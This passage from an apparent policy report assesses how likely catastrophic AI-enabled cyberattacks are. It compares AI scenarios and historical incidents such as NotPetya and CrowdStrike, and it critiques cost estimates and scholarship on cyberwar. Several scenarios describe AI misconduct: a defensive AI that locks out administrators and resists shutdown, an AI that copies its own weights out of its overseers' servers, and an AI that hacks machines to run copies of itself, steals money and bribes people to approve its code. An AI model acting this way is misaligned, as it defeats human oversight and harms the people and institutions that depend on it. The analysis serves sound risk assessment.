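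Vagueness matters less for planning than for forecasting. A bank can prepare to work without the internet whether the cause is a hacker, a storm or a bad software update. Vagueness becomes a problem when the companies use the same scenario to persuade Congress, which they are reportedly racing to "educate". Legislators need to know how an attack would happen to decide which measures would prevent it.

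A rehearsal can also be useful because the players don't know what caused the attack. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players act as the US president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In it, cyberattacks cripple American infrastructure and kill dozens of people (*FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12*, 2025), and the players don't know whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI is responsible.

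Each suspect calls for a different response. A threat of retaliation might stop China but probably not an AI, and switching off data centres to stop an AI would be a terrible mistake if China were about to attack by other means. The exercise is good evidence that governments need a way to tell these attackers apart quickly. The organisers assumed the attack would succeed, as in RAND's 1996 exercise. Dozens of deaths would be far fewer than in most "cyber Pearl Harbor" stories, though perhaps enough to meet California's legal threshold.

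### A stolen model

AI 2027, first published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario about a race between the leading American and Chinese AI companies. Its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts that China will steal the weights of the best American model in early 2027. Weights are the numbers that a company produces by training a model. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

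Dean adapts a scale from RAND that has five levels of attacker. The lowest is a hobbyist with up to $1,000 and a few days. The highest is one of the world's most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. A company is secure at a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that attacker from stealing its model weights in under two months. Dean thought that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were at the second level in December 2024, able to resist professional hackers with about $10,000 but not an organised criminal group or a disgruntled employee. About 1,000 of their staff worked with the weights, any of whom might have tried to steal them.

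In the forecast, the leading American company tries to reach the third level in 2026, mainly by restricting fast connections out of its data centres. This helps because weights are so large that copying them takes time, but it isn't enough to stop a state, and China steals them. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company improve its security, but getting from the third level to the fifth takes about a year.

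Secrets about how to train a model are harder to protect than its weights, partly because an employee could memorize them. Dean considers an attacker who needs to steal only 1 kilobyte a month of the most important ideas, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights. He describes this as around a million times less data, but it is about two billion times less.

Dean partly based these estimates on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops, who largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. The polls support the prediction of a theft better than they support its date of early 2027, which depends on the rest of AI 2027. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research so quickly that the best model of December 2027 speeds up that research a thousandfold. This assumption is the most important one because it gives each side a reason to steal from the other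 and to sabotage what it can't steal.

The sabotage in this forecast is narrower than "cyberwarfare" suggests, because Dean defines its success by how much of a rival's gain in research speed it prevents and doesn't count money or deaths. He measures hacking ability by a "hacking horizon". An AI with a one-week horizon can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five professionals a week. A model with a long horizon could also attack targets such as hospitals or banks, but that doesn't show whether a government would use it that way. A stolen model would probably help China most by doing the work of many specialists at once. The theft would change more if the weights then leaked to criminals.

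Dean also estimates the chance that an AI will steal itself by copying itself to servers outside the buildings where its overseers meant to keep it. This would be the first of the steps missing from Amodei's scenario. It is harder than what OpenAI's agents did, because an agent can escape a test environment and attack other companies without moving its weights.

### A defender that locks everyone out

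"CyberChain Reaction", a 2025 scenario by RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, involves no attacker. A new AI system for cyber defence works so well that organisations across the United States install it, and by 2027 every important sector uses it. In 2028 it starts to pursue perfect security. It floods staff with alerts, treats human delay as a risk and locks administrators out. When they try to shut it down, it treats this as another attack and tightens its restrictions further. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. Removing the system takes a long time because it has embedded itself in backups and in firmware, the basic software built into a machine's hardware, and the United States has to ask for foreign aid.

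This story begins more believably than most cyberattack scenarios, because the AI doesn't have to break in anywhere. Its victims have given it access that an attacker would need years to gain. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 showed that a single security product can stop computers all over the world. The middle of the story is less believable, because Kalra and Boudreaux have to assume that organisations in every sector let one system overrule their own administrators, and that none of them keeps a way to switch it off. Some organisations surely would do this, but it's hard to believe that hospitals, banks, ports and the government all would. Hospitals and ports could also disconnect or replace machines, though slowly and at great expense.

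Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimated that the scenario would cost $13.3 trillion. They reasoned that the disruption would be like a severe hurricane hitting the whole United States, and averaged a low and a high estimate based on past hurricanes. The low estimate, $1.28 trillion, scales up Hurricane Sandy's effect on 22 million people in New York and New Jersey to the whole country. The high estimate uses Hurricane Maria, which did $90 billion in damage to Puerto Rico, equal to 87% of the island's annual GDP. The same share of American GDP is $25.4 trillion.

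That average is too high to take seriously, because the larger estimate is twenty times the smaller and dominates it. The geometric mean, which suits such wide ranges better, is about $5.7 trillion. Hurricanes also destroy houses, roads and power lines, which a computer lockout would leave standing. The low estimate seems closer to the truth, though it probably still includes a lot of physical damage that a lockout wouldn't cause. It is more than ten times the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

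Stix and colleagues also give figures of $2.26 trillion and $3 billion, which are easy to confuse with this one. The first belongs to another of Kalra and Boudreaux's scenarios, in which power companies hand control of the grid to AI systems that pursue the wrong target and impose longer and longer blackouts. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. They then multiplied the missing electricity by $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, an estimate of what customers lose in an outage of 8 to 16 hours:

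- Low: 82 million megawatt-hours × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion
- High: 246 million megawatt-hours × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion

The average is $2.26 trillion. The paper prints the low figure as $0.82 billion, but the average is only correct if that figure is $0.82 trillion. The arithmetic is sound, but a price based on outages of less than a day may be badly wrong for a shortage that lasts a season.

The $3 billion figure is for a 2022 scenario by Rohin Shah and colleagues, in which an AI secretly hacks into other computers to run copies of itself. The copies steal billions of dollars from financial systems, and the AI uses the money to bribe people into approving its code. Of the three scenarios, only this one involves an AI breaking into other people's systems. Its cost is by far the lowest, partly because Stix and colleagues counted only the stolen money and left out the cost of finding and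 removing the copies.

### Which scenarios explain how the attack would work?

| Scenario | Who does the harm | Claimed damage | Date | Assumption that carries most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet botnet (Amodei) | Misaligned AI agents | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Possible by March to September 2027 | Agents gain ability much faster than developers can correct them |
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | Unknown to the players | Crippled infrastructure, dozens of deaths | Near future | Somebody is able to do it |
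| Theft of a leading model (Dean) | The Chinese state | A lost American lead in AI | Early 2027 | AI soon automates AI research |
| CyberChain Reaction (Kalra and Boudreaux) | A defensive AI | $13.3 trillion, as Stix and colleagues estimate it | 2028 | Every sector gives one system power to overrule its administrators |
| Grid-balancing AI (Kalra and Boudreaux) | AI systems that run the grid | $2.26 trillion, as Stix and colleagues estimate it | 2028 | Utilities can't take back control |

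Dean's forecast explains the most, with an attacker, a target and a security level for each stage. Kalra and Boudreaux explain how their AI systems come to do harm but only briefly address why nobody can stop them. Amodei gives a starting point, the Hugging Face incident, and an outcome, but says very little about how one would lead to the other. Altman's remark and the companies' "day after" planning, as reported, cover only outcomes.

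Writing about AI is often vague in this way. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI, and found 40. Only 12 had an outcome definite enough to put a price on, and four of those outcomes were human extinction, from which we can learn little about cyberattacks.

Adding detail to a scenario usually makes it less likely to come true, because every extra step also has to happen. Detail makes the scenario sound more convincing, but it also lets other people look for the weakest step. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, for instance, starts from $100 billion in damage and works backwards to what the attackers would have to do. Nobody has yet published a comparable analysis of Amodei's botnet. A good place to start would be how long agents could keep control of hijacked machines while people tried to remove the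 agents.

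## What are the worst cyber disruptions so far?

No cyber incident has clearly exceeded the roughly $10 billion in damage that NotPetya caused in 2017. In most large incidents, the victims restored their main services within about two weeks. AI played no known part in any of these incidents before 2026, and its part in the 2026 incidents seems to have been small or indirect.

| Incident | Cause | Reach | Time to recover | Cost |
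|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | North Korean worm | About 230,000 computers, many in English hospitals | Hours to stop the spread; about a week for the hospitals | $1 billion to $4 billion |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian worm disguised as ransomware | About 660,000 computers, three-quarters of them in Ukraine | Ten days for Maersk's network; months for some companies | About $10 billion |
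| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Ransomware gang | Pipeline that carries nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel | Five days to restart | $4.4 million ransom; wider cost unknown |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Russian attack on satellite modems | Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Days to weeks | Unknown |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Russian attack on a Ukrainian phone company | 24 million mobile customers | Eight days | About $95 million in lost revenue |
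| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Ransomware gang | Payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the United States | About two weeks for most pharmacy claims; months for the rest | About $3 billion to its owner |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update (an accident) | 8.5 million Windows computers | Ten days for nearly all of them | $5.4 billion to the largest US companies |
| Jaguar Land Rover, September 2025 | Criminal hackers | The carmaker and about 5,000 other organisations | Five weeks to begin restarting production | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) |
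| Supermarket freezers, October and November 2026 | Unknown attackers | About 700 victims in France, then dozens of shops in at least six countries | Two hours to regain control in one shop | Millions of dollars |
| Binance, October 2026 | North Korean hackers, according to the FBI | One cryptocurrency exchange | Unknown | $6.3 billion stolen, $2.85 billion of it soon frozen |
| US outages, November 2026 | Software and equipment faults, according to officials | Microsoft email in 70 countries; all US flight departures | Hours to about a day | Unknown |

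The costs in the table measure different things. The figure for Change Healthcare comes from the accounts of its owner, UnitedHealth, and leaves out the losses of hospitals that went unpaid. Parametrix, which models cyber losses for insurers, estimated the cost of the CrowdStrike failure only for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, included suppliers and dealers in its estimate for Jaguar Land Rover. Nobody has established a death toll for any of these incidents, though studies of ransomware in hospitals suggest that delayed care can kill patients.

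### How NotPetya spread and how companies recovered

The NotPetya worm first spread through M.E.Doc, a program most companies doing business in Ukraine used to file their taxes. In the spring of 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence broke into the servers that sent out M.E.Doc's updates. On 27 June they used those servers to deliver the worm, and computers running M.E.Doc installed it as they would any other update.

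From there it spread through each company's network in two ways. It used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April. EternalBlue worked on Windows machines that lacked a patch Microsoft had released in March. The worm also copied passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, including fully patched ones, so a company that had patched nearly all its computers could still lose most of them.

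The worm then made the whole disk unreadable and displayed a fake ransom demand. Nobody could decrypt the disk even if the victim paid. Halstead and Righetti explain that WannaCry had done less harm to each machine because it encrypted mainly data files, which victims could sometimes recover.

Most of the infections were in Ukraine, where the worm hit ministries, banks, airports and companies. It often reached foreign companies through their Ukrainian offices. The foreign victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drugmaker Merck, and TNT Express, a European delivery company owned by FedEx.

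Maersk's recovery is the best known. The worm disrupted 17 of its 76 port terminals, and staff took bookings through WhatsApp and private email accounts. The company had backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, which record who may log in to what. The worm had wiped every domain controller except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the worm reached it. Employees carried its data to Britain and rebuilt the network from there. In ten days they reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The disruption still cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million.

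Other companies took longer to recover. Merck lost production of a vaccine and had to borrow doses from a US government stockpile, and FedEx told investors that TNT might never fully restore some of its systems. Reinstalling office computers was relatively quick, but making up for lost production or rebuilding old systems that nobody had backed up properly took months.

It also helped Maersk that NotPetya's makers released it and left it to run. Once staff had isolated and rebuilt a machine, nobody tried to take it back. Victims of Amodei's botnet would find recovery much harder, because its agents would keep finding new ways in.

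### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

The usual source for the $10 billion estimate is Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack. He gave the figure to the journalist Andy Greenberg, who published it in 2018. Bossert was in a good position to know, but nobody has published the calculations behind his figure.

Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature and found only one estimate of NotPetya's cost with a published method, by the economist Matteo Crosignani and co-authors (2023). Crosignani's team looked through company filings, newspaper articles and Greenberg's book *Sandworm* for firms that NotPetya had infected. They excluded firms in Ukraine and Russia, and organisations such as hospitals and government agencies that don't publish the financial data the team needed. That left eight firms, which together reported $1.8 billion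 in lost or delayed revenue and repair costs.

The team then measured the knock-on losses by comparing the financial results of the eight firms' suppliers and customers with those of similar companies that had no such connection. If the two groups would otherwise have done about equally well, the difference between them is the effect of the attack. The customers' revenue was $7.3 billion lower than expected from this comparison, so the knock-on losses were about four times the direct ones. Together they come to $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

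This total could be too high. A customer that couldn't deliver its goods may have lost the sale to a rival or made it a few months later, and in either case the economy lost less than the customer did. Adding up lost revenue along a supply chain can also count the same goods more than once. But the total leaves out Ukraine, which had three-quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti adjusted for this omission, allowing for Ukraine's much lower incomes, and got about $17 billion.

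They also tried a cruder method that gave a much lower estimate. Ukraine's finance minister had claimed that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, or about $560 million. Spread over about 500,000 infections in Ukraine, that is roughly $1,100 each. They scaled this up for richer countries by income per person, so they counted a German infection as 17 times as costly, and reached a world total of $2.6 billion. Both inputs are weak. The infection count comes from one anonymous expert, who extrapolated from the companies he had helped. In the same article that quoted the minister, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations".

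The Crosignani estimate deserves more weight because it uses a comparison group and losses that companies reported. Halstead and Righetti reach the same conclusion. "About $10 billion" is therefore reasonable, as long as readers know the true figure could be $3 billion or $17 billion.

### Why most other damage figures are worse

Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance, has compiled the best-known list of historical "cyber catastrophes", with 21 events since 1998. To qualify, an event must have caused at least $800 million in damage across at least 10 to 25 companies. That amount is less than a hundredth of this report's threshold for a catastrophic attack. The two largest losses on his list came from early email worms, MyDoom ($67 billion) and SoBig ($65 billion).

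Those figures are probably far too high. If they were right, NotPetya would not be the costliest cyberattack, and the costliest would already have come two-thirds of the way to $100 billion. Johansmeyer warns that many of his figures come from popular media and company blogs, and that almost none come with an explanation of how they were calculated. When sources disagreed, he took the higher figure. For SoBig, speakers and documents at one congressional hearing in November 2003 gave figures from $500 million to $30 billion. One of his sources puts the damage from the Melissa worm of 1999 at more than $1 billion, but the worm's creator admitted in his plea agreement to causing more than $80 million in damage.

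Halstead and Righetti traced many of the very large early figures to mi2g, a security company that used a secret model and had a financial reason to attract attention. By its figures, damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. Over the same years, an annual survey of hundreds of American organisations, which the FBI helped run, found that losses grew only 1.6-fold. If mi2g's 1999 figure is right and losses grew at the survey's rate, major attacks in 2003 cost about $4 billion, not the $120 billion mi2g estimated. Some organisations in the survey didn't report every break-in, and each calculated its costs differently, but the questions were similar every year, so the survey is a better guide to growth than to totals. Halstead and Righetti say they wouldn't be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

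Johansmeyer argues partly that cyber risk is smaller than many people claim, so it makes sense for him to use the higher figures. If even these inflated figures stay below $100 billion, the true ones almost certainly do too. But using them makes his list a poor guide to trends. The list shows enormous losses in 2003 and 2004 and much smaller ones since, but much of that decline may reflect the end of mi2g's estimates rather than cyberattacks becoming less dangerous.

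Later figures have similar problems. News reports and datasets attribute estimates of both $4 billion and $8 billion for WannaCry to the same company, Cyence, but Halstead and Righetti couldn't find the original of either. The two published estimates of its cost to the English health service are £5.9 million and £92 million. Scaling these up to the world economy gives a range of $4.4 billion to $68 billion. The upper end is not credible, because WannaCry hurt English hospitals far more than it hurt most organisations.

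For an upper limit on WannaCry's cost, Halstead and Righetti assumed that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000 by their estimate. (Dividing their rounded NotPetya total of $10 billion by 664,000 infections gives about $15,000.) At $17,000 each, WannaCry's 230,000 infections would have cost about $4 billion.

GovAI's *Global Cybercrime Damages* (March 2026), by Kamile Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, examines estimates of all cybercrime in a year. A huge annual total doesn't mean that any single event came close to a catastrophe, because thousands of small frauds can add up to the same amount.

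### Disruptions from 2021 to 2025

In both the Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare attacks, the attackers used a stolen password to log in to a remote-access system without multi-factor authentication, so AI that writes better exploits would have made little difference. At Colonial, they infected the office computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Panic buying then emptied many petrol stations.

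The attack on Change Healthcare did more damage because so many hospitals and pharmacies relied on the company for payment, and many had no quick substitute. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, but it reached much further, also because so many organizations relied on one company. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then 8.5 million computers had crashed, and many had to be restarted by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The update destroyed no data, however, so each machine was easy to repair once someone reached it.

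The cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover was damaging mainly because it stopped production for so long. The company built no cars for five weeks, and its suppliers went without orders. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help. The Cyber Monitoring Centre considers the attack the most economically damaging cyber event to hit Britain, although most of the damage came from disruption at a single company.

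The attacks on Viasat and Kyivstar came closest in purpose to a cyber Pearl Harbor, because a state carried them out in wartime to disable communications. Russian hackers disabled Viasat's modems about an hour before the invasion of Ukraine began. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 German wind turbines, which kept running. The attack on Kyivstar cut off the usual phone service of more than half of Ukraine's population and silenced some air-raid alerts. Kyivstar restored all services in eight days.

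### What part did AI play in 2026?

On the night of 1 November, attackers turned up the temperature in supermarket fridges and freezers across Europe, three weeks after a similar attack in France. The Paris prosecutor's office counted around 700 victims of the October attack (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). The November attack affected more than 50 shops in Belgium and fewer in other countries. One Swedish supermarket found its freezers set to 50 degrees Celsius. The attacks spoiled tons of food and cost millions of dollars, according to ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). French blood banks also had trouble with their refrigerators.

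*How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) found no clear evidence that the attackers used AI or automation. They had little need for it, since the French fridges had been connected directly to the internet with default passwords, according to the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Some controllers were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. A former FBI official told Sabin that Russia was a reasonable first suspect, while others have suggested Iran. A spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity agency told Martin that identifying the attackers might never be possible.

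The freezer attacks caused tiny financial losses, but they are the most worrying of the year's incidents in one respect. The attackers could cause the same physical harm in many places in one night because hundreds of shops used similar controllers, whereas most industrial plants have controllers that differ from one plant to the next.

The Binance theft was much larger. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) gives the company's account. In June an engineer who wanted a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September they offered one of those colleagues a fake job, and during the second interview they told the colleague to download a test assignment containing malicious code. By 29 October they had reached the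 tools that control the company's cryptocurrency wallets. They then emptied the wallets in about 20 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026).

The FBI blamed a North Korean state group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. The same group stole $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025 (Matthews, 2026, *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). The $6.3 billion theft is more than half the size of NotPetya's damage, but comparing the two is misleading because the stolen money still exists, while NotPetya's victims lost working time and equipment that nobody gained. Other platforms quickly froze $2.85 billion of the stolen money, which leaves about $3.5 billion, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

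AI's part in the theft is unclear. The hackers used an AI tool as bait, and Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among their techniques without explaining how much it mattered. To hide the money, they moved it to a new wallet every 25 seconds, probably with automation, but an ordinary script can do that without AI. The crucial steps were fake job interviews and stolen credentials, which North Korean hackers have used for years.

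The November outages in the United States had no known attacker. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November and stayed unreliable for most of a day. On the afternoon of 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures at every airport in the country. JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency also had failures within days. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA says the halt did not directly cause all of the cancellations. The next day, *No Signs of Hacking in FAA Ground Stop* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that officials had found no evidence of hacking and that the FBI was reportedly examining a software update. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) recounts that officials later said there was no evidence of hacking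 in the outages as a whole. In a separate incident at around the same time, hackers leaked data on some of JPMorgan's customers.

AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026), in the Financial Times, reports that US officials blamed them on a rush to update software. AI now finds flaws faster than organisations can safely fix them. This explanation is plausible but fits some cases better than others. Microsoft blamed a defect in a fix it had made in July, along with heavy traffic and servers that were already offline, and denied that AI tools were responsible. The aviation agency's trouble began while a contractor was installing a router, and the National Security Agency cited routine maintenance. Nobody has published an investigation of the outages as a group, and the federal board that used to review major cyber incidents has had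 no members since January 2025.

Figures from Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, also suggest that AI has not yet transformed cybercrime. The company tracked about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average rise of about 36% a year. In the first nine months of 2026 it tracked 7,500, about 40% above the 2025 rate, so growth has sped up only slightly. The company's head of security research told Wilson that AI had not run any of the 2026 attacks by itself, though some attackers may have used AI tools.

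Sabin reports that in October a Chinese-linked group used an AI-powered tool called Artex against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries within 11 days. The campaign's aim was espionage, but that speed would matter a great deal in a destructive attack.

### How far away is $100 billion?

NotPetya would have had to do about ten times as much damage to reach $100 billion, or about six times as much if the $17 billion estimate is right. Reaching that total would take 40 simultaneous stoppages like Jaguar Land Rover's. Quick recovery is one reason past attacks fell so far short. Colonial restarted its pipeline in five days, Kyivstar restored its network in eight, and Maersk rebuilt its network in ten. A main service rarely stays down for as long as Jaguar Land Rover's five weeks, though full recovery often takes months.

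The two most expensive disruptions were limited in different ways. NotPetya destroyed the contents of the machines it reached, but it reached only about 660,000. The CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers but damaged none of them permanently. If an attacker had wiped that many at NotPetya's average cost of about $15,000 each, the damage would have been almost $130 billion. This is a very rough estimate, since the cost per machine could be quite different in an attack of that size. But a single supplier's update has already reached that many computers in one morning, and NotPetya's makers showed in 2017 that attackers can take over a supplier's updates.

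## Is cyberwar limited by nature, and does AI remove the limits?

Governments have usually gained little from cyberattacks, and scholars have good explanations for this, which the war in Ukraine mostly supports. But an attack that gains the attacker no political advantage can still do enormous damage, so these explanations don't rule out a catastrophe. AI has begun to reduce the skill and time that attacks require. It does much less to give governments a reason to attack or to protect them from retaliation, but those considerations matter less to lone attackers and perhaps not at all to AI agents.

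### Would a cyberattack be an act of war?

Thomas Rid, then at King's College London, made the best-known sceptical argument in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). Drawing on the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, he says an act of war must be potentially lethal and a means to a political end. He adds that the side responsible must become known at some point. No cyberattack had met all these conditions, so he concluded that cyberwar had never happened and probably never would. He classed the known attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

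His colleague John Stone (2012), in *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, objects that an act of war doesn't have to kill anyone. In 1943 American bombers twice attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, Germany, killing 203 people on the ground in the first raid and 276 in the second. The Americans wanted to stop production, and the deaths were incidental. Stone argues that if war had to be lethal, these raids would count only as sabotage, and so would much of Western warfare since then, which aims to break equipment rather than kill people. He also argues that a state could wage war in secret and never admit it.

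The Schweinfurt example is weak because Rid requires only that an act be potentially lethal, and a raid that kills hundreds of people clearly is. Stone has a better case on secrecy, since wrecking a country's power stations would still be an act of war even if nobody could prove who did it. Rid replied in *More Attacks Less Violence* (2013) that computer code can't hurt a human body directly, so an attacker has to find a computer-controlled machine and turn it into a weapon. This helps explain why most cyberattacks injure nobody, but it doesn't limit the harm an attacker can do after taking control of a dangerous machine.

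The definition of war matters to lawyers and military alliances, but very little to forecasters. A worm that did $100 billion in damage and killed nobody would be a catastrophic cyberattack, even though Rid could correctly call it sabotage rather than war.

### What could a government gain?

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, asks what an attacker would get out of a cyberwar. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), he complains that pessimists look only at what attackers could do and ignore why they would do it. Any driver waiting at a crossing could kill the people walking in front of the car, but they cross anyway, because drivers have nothing to gain by it. His argument about states has four steps:

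1. Governments use force either to take something or to make an opponent change its behaviour.
2. Most damage from a cyberattack is temporary, so the attacker can't take or hold anything without sending in ordinary forces before the victim recovers.
3. A threat works only if the victim believes it. To prove that it can shut down a phone network, the attacker has to give away something about how, and the victim can then fix the weakness.
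4. Cyberattacks are therefore useful mainly to countries that already have the stronger military and are prepared to use it.

Gartzke calls cyber capabilities "use and lose" because revealing them helps opponents defend against them. By contrast, the United States could reveal in the 1990s that it had stealth aircraft without making them much easier to shoot down. He also points out that anonymity protects an attacker from punishment but makes coercion harder, because a victim can't give in to an opponent it can't identify.

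Gartzke then applies the argument to Pearl Harbor. Japan attacked the American fleet to gain time to seize oil in Southeast Asia and fortify what it had taken. He imagines that Japan's bombs could have disabled the ships for only hours, days or perhaps weeks. Japan would still have been at war with the United States but would have gained almost none of the time it wanted, so its leaders would almost certainly have preferred not to attack. He concludes that there will be no cyber Pearl Harbor, except possibly from a country that thinks it can fight the American military directly.

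That exception matters more now than it did in 2013. If China invaded Taiwan, a few days of confusion among American forces might help the invasion a great deal, even if every computer worked again the following week.

Gartzke's argument also concerns power rather than cost. He accepts that shutting down power grids or airports could be "tremendously costly", but says that the victim would recover and the balance of power would stay the same. A two-week shutdown that cost $100 billion would be compatible with his theory. The theory gives good reasons to think that governments will rarely want to cause such a shutdown, but it doesn't show that they can't.

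American officials came to share part of his view. In its 2023 cyber strategy, the Defense Department accepted that cyber capabilities do little to deter anyone if a country holds them in reserve or uses them alone (quoted in Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, *The End of the Gray Zone?*, 2026).

In *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, Kello (2013) made the main case against the sceptics. He argued that cyberweapons cause new kinds of harm that fall between war and peace, which scholars will miss if they look only for conquest and coercion. He then debated Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who shares Gartzke's doubts, in *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014). Lindsay asked where all the major cyberattacks were if attacking was so easy, and Kello replied by asking where all the nuclear attacks were. Governments may be holding back because they fear retaliation, so the lack of attacks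 could be a sign of how dangerous the weapons are.

Kello is right that the lack of catastrophic cyberattacks doesn't prove that nobody could carry one out. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak, because everyone has known that those work since the United States destroyed two cities with them. Nobody has demonstrated a catastrophic cyberattack, so outsiders can't tell whether governments are restraining themselves or are unable to carry one out.

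Kello is more convincing about accidents. A government could mistake spying for preparations to attack, or private hackers could start a crisis that no government wanted. During the 2007 attacks on Estonia, Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause. Kello writes that a physical catastrophe may be the least probable of the dangers he describes.

### Why have attacks taken so much work?

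Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best evidence of how hard it is to break machinery by hacking. The United States and Israel reportedly built it. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the worm had to travel on USB sticks and on computers that engineers carried in. It spread through several previously unknown flaws in Windows and searched for the Siemens software used to program the plant's controllers. It then changed the controllers' instructions so that the centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning very fast, ran at speeds that wore them out, while operators saw normal readings. Stuxnet also infected many computers outside Natanz, but it acted only on equipment set up like the plant's.

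In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay concludes that the complexity of turning code into a weapon makes attacking harder and defending easier than most people assume. In his exchange with Kello, he notes that President George W. Bush reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than Stuxnet but excluded the staff, equipment and experience the intelligence agencies already had. The attackers also spent years preparing, and Wilson reports that they built a physical replica of Iran's centrifuge system to test the worm. Iran had made their job easier by keeping default passwords and not patching known flaws. Even so, the attack destroyed only hundreds of centrifuges, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

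Lindsay argues that the need for secrecy limited the damage. The attackers made the worm reduce the plant's efficiency gradually, because a sudden breakdown would have led Iran to look for the cause. So Stuxnet doesn't show how much they could have destroyed. If they had been willing to get caught, they might have broken many more centrifuges at once. Stuxnet is strong evidence that a precise, secret attack takes substantial resources, but much weaker evidence that a crude one does.

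Lennart Maschmeyer turned this kind of observation into a general theory in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Hackers work inside systems that other people designed and run, and they usually have to stay hidden until they strike. A more damaging attack tends to require more knowledge of those systems, which takes time to gain and gives defenders more chances to notice. Hackers who hurry understand less, so the attack may fail or do something they didn't intend. If they let malware spread by itself, they gain speed and reach but can't choose where it goes. Maschmeyer concludes that improving speed, intensity or control usually worsens the other two. In a、passage quoted by Bahrami and colleagues, he says this leaves most operations "too slow, too weak, or too volatile" to be strategically useful.

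Stuxnet's makers got good control but needed years, while NotPetya's makers got speed and reach but hit companies around the world, including in Russia. Maschmeyer's theory is probably the most useful of the sceptical arguments, because researchers can test it by measuring how long operations take and what they achieve. Volatility is a problem for a general who wants a predictable weapon, but it doesn't protect victims. An attacker who doesn't care about control can have both speed and intensity. The theory is therefore a better reason to doubt planned cyberwar than to doubt that a worm could spread out of control.

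### What happened in recent wars?

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine came close to the conditions under which Gartzke thought cyberattacks would work best, since a strong country attacked a weaker one and had an army ready to exploit any disruption. According to Bahrami and colleagues, Russia tried to cripple Ukraine's communications and energy systems at the start, but the attacks were limited and Ukraine recovered quickly. Most later attacks had little connection to the fighting. Russian hackers turned mainly to propaganda and gathering intelligence for missile and drone strikes. Even the Kyivstar outage didn't lead to a Russian breakthrough.

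Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine achieved less than Gartzke's theory would suggest. Maschmeyer's explanation fits better, because hackers who need many months to prepare an attack can't easily keep up with an army that changes its plans every week. But Ukraine had been defending itself against Russian hackers since 2014, and foreign governments and technology companies helped it. Russia also had missiles that could destroy a power station, so it had less need to hack one. A country that wanted to damage the United States without firing missiles at it wouldn't have that alternative.

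Hackers have been more successful against Iran. Bahrami and colleagues attribute a series of attacks there to Israel:

| Date | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Petrol stations | About 80% of more than 4,300 stations disabled |
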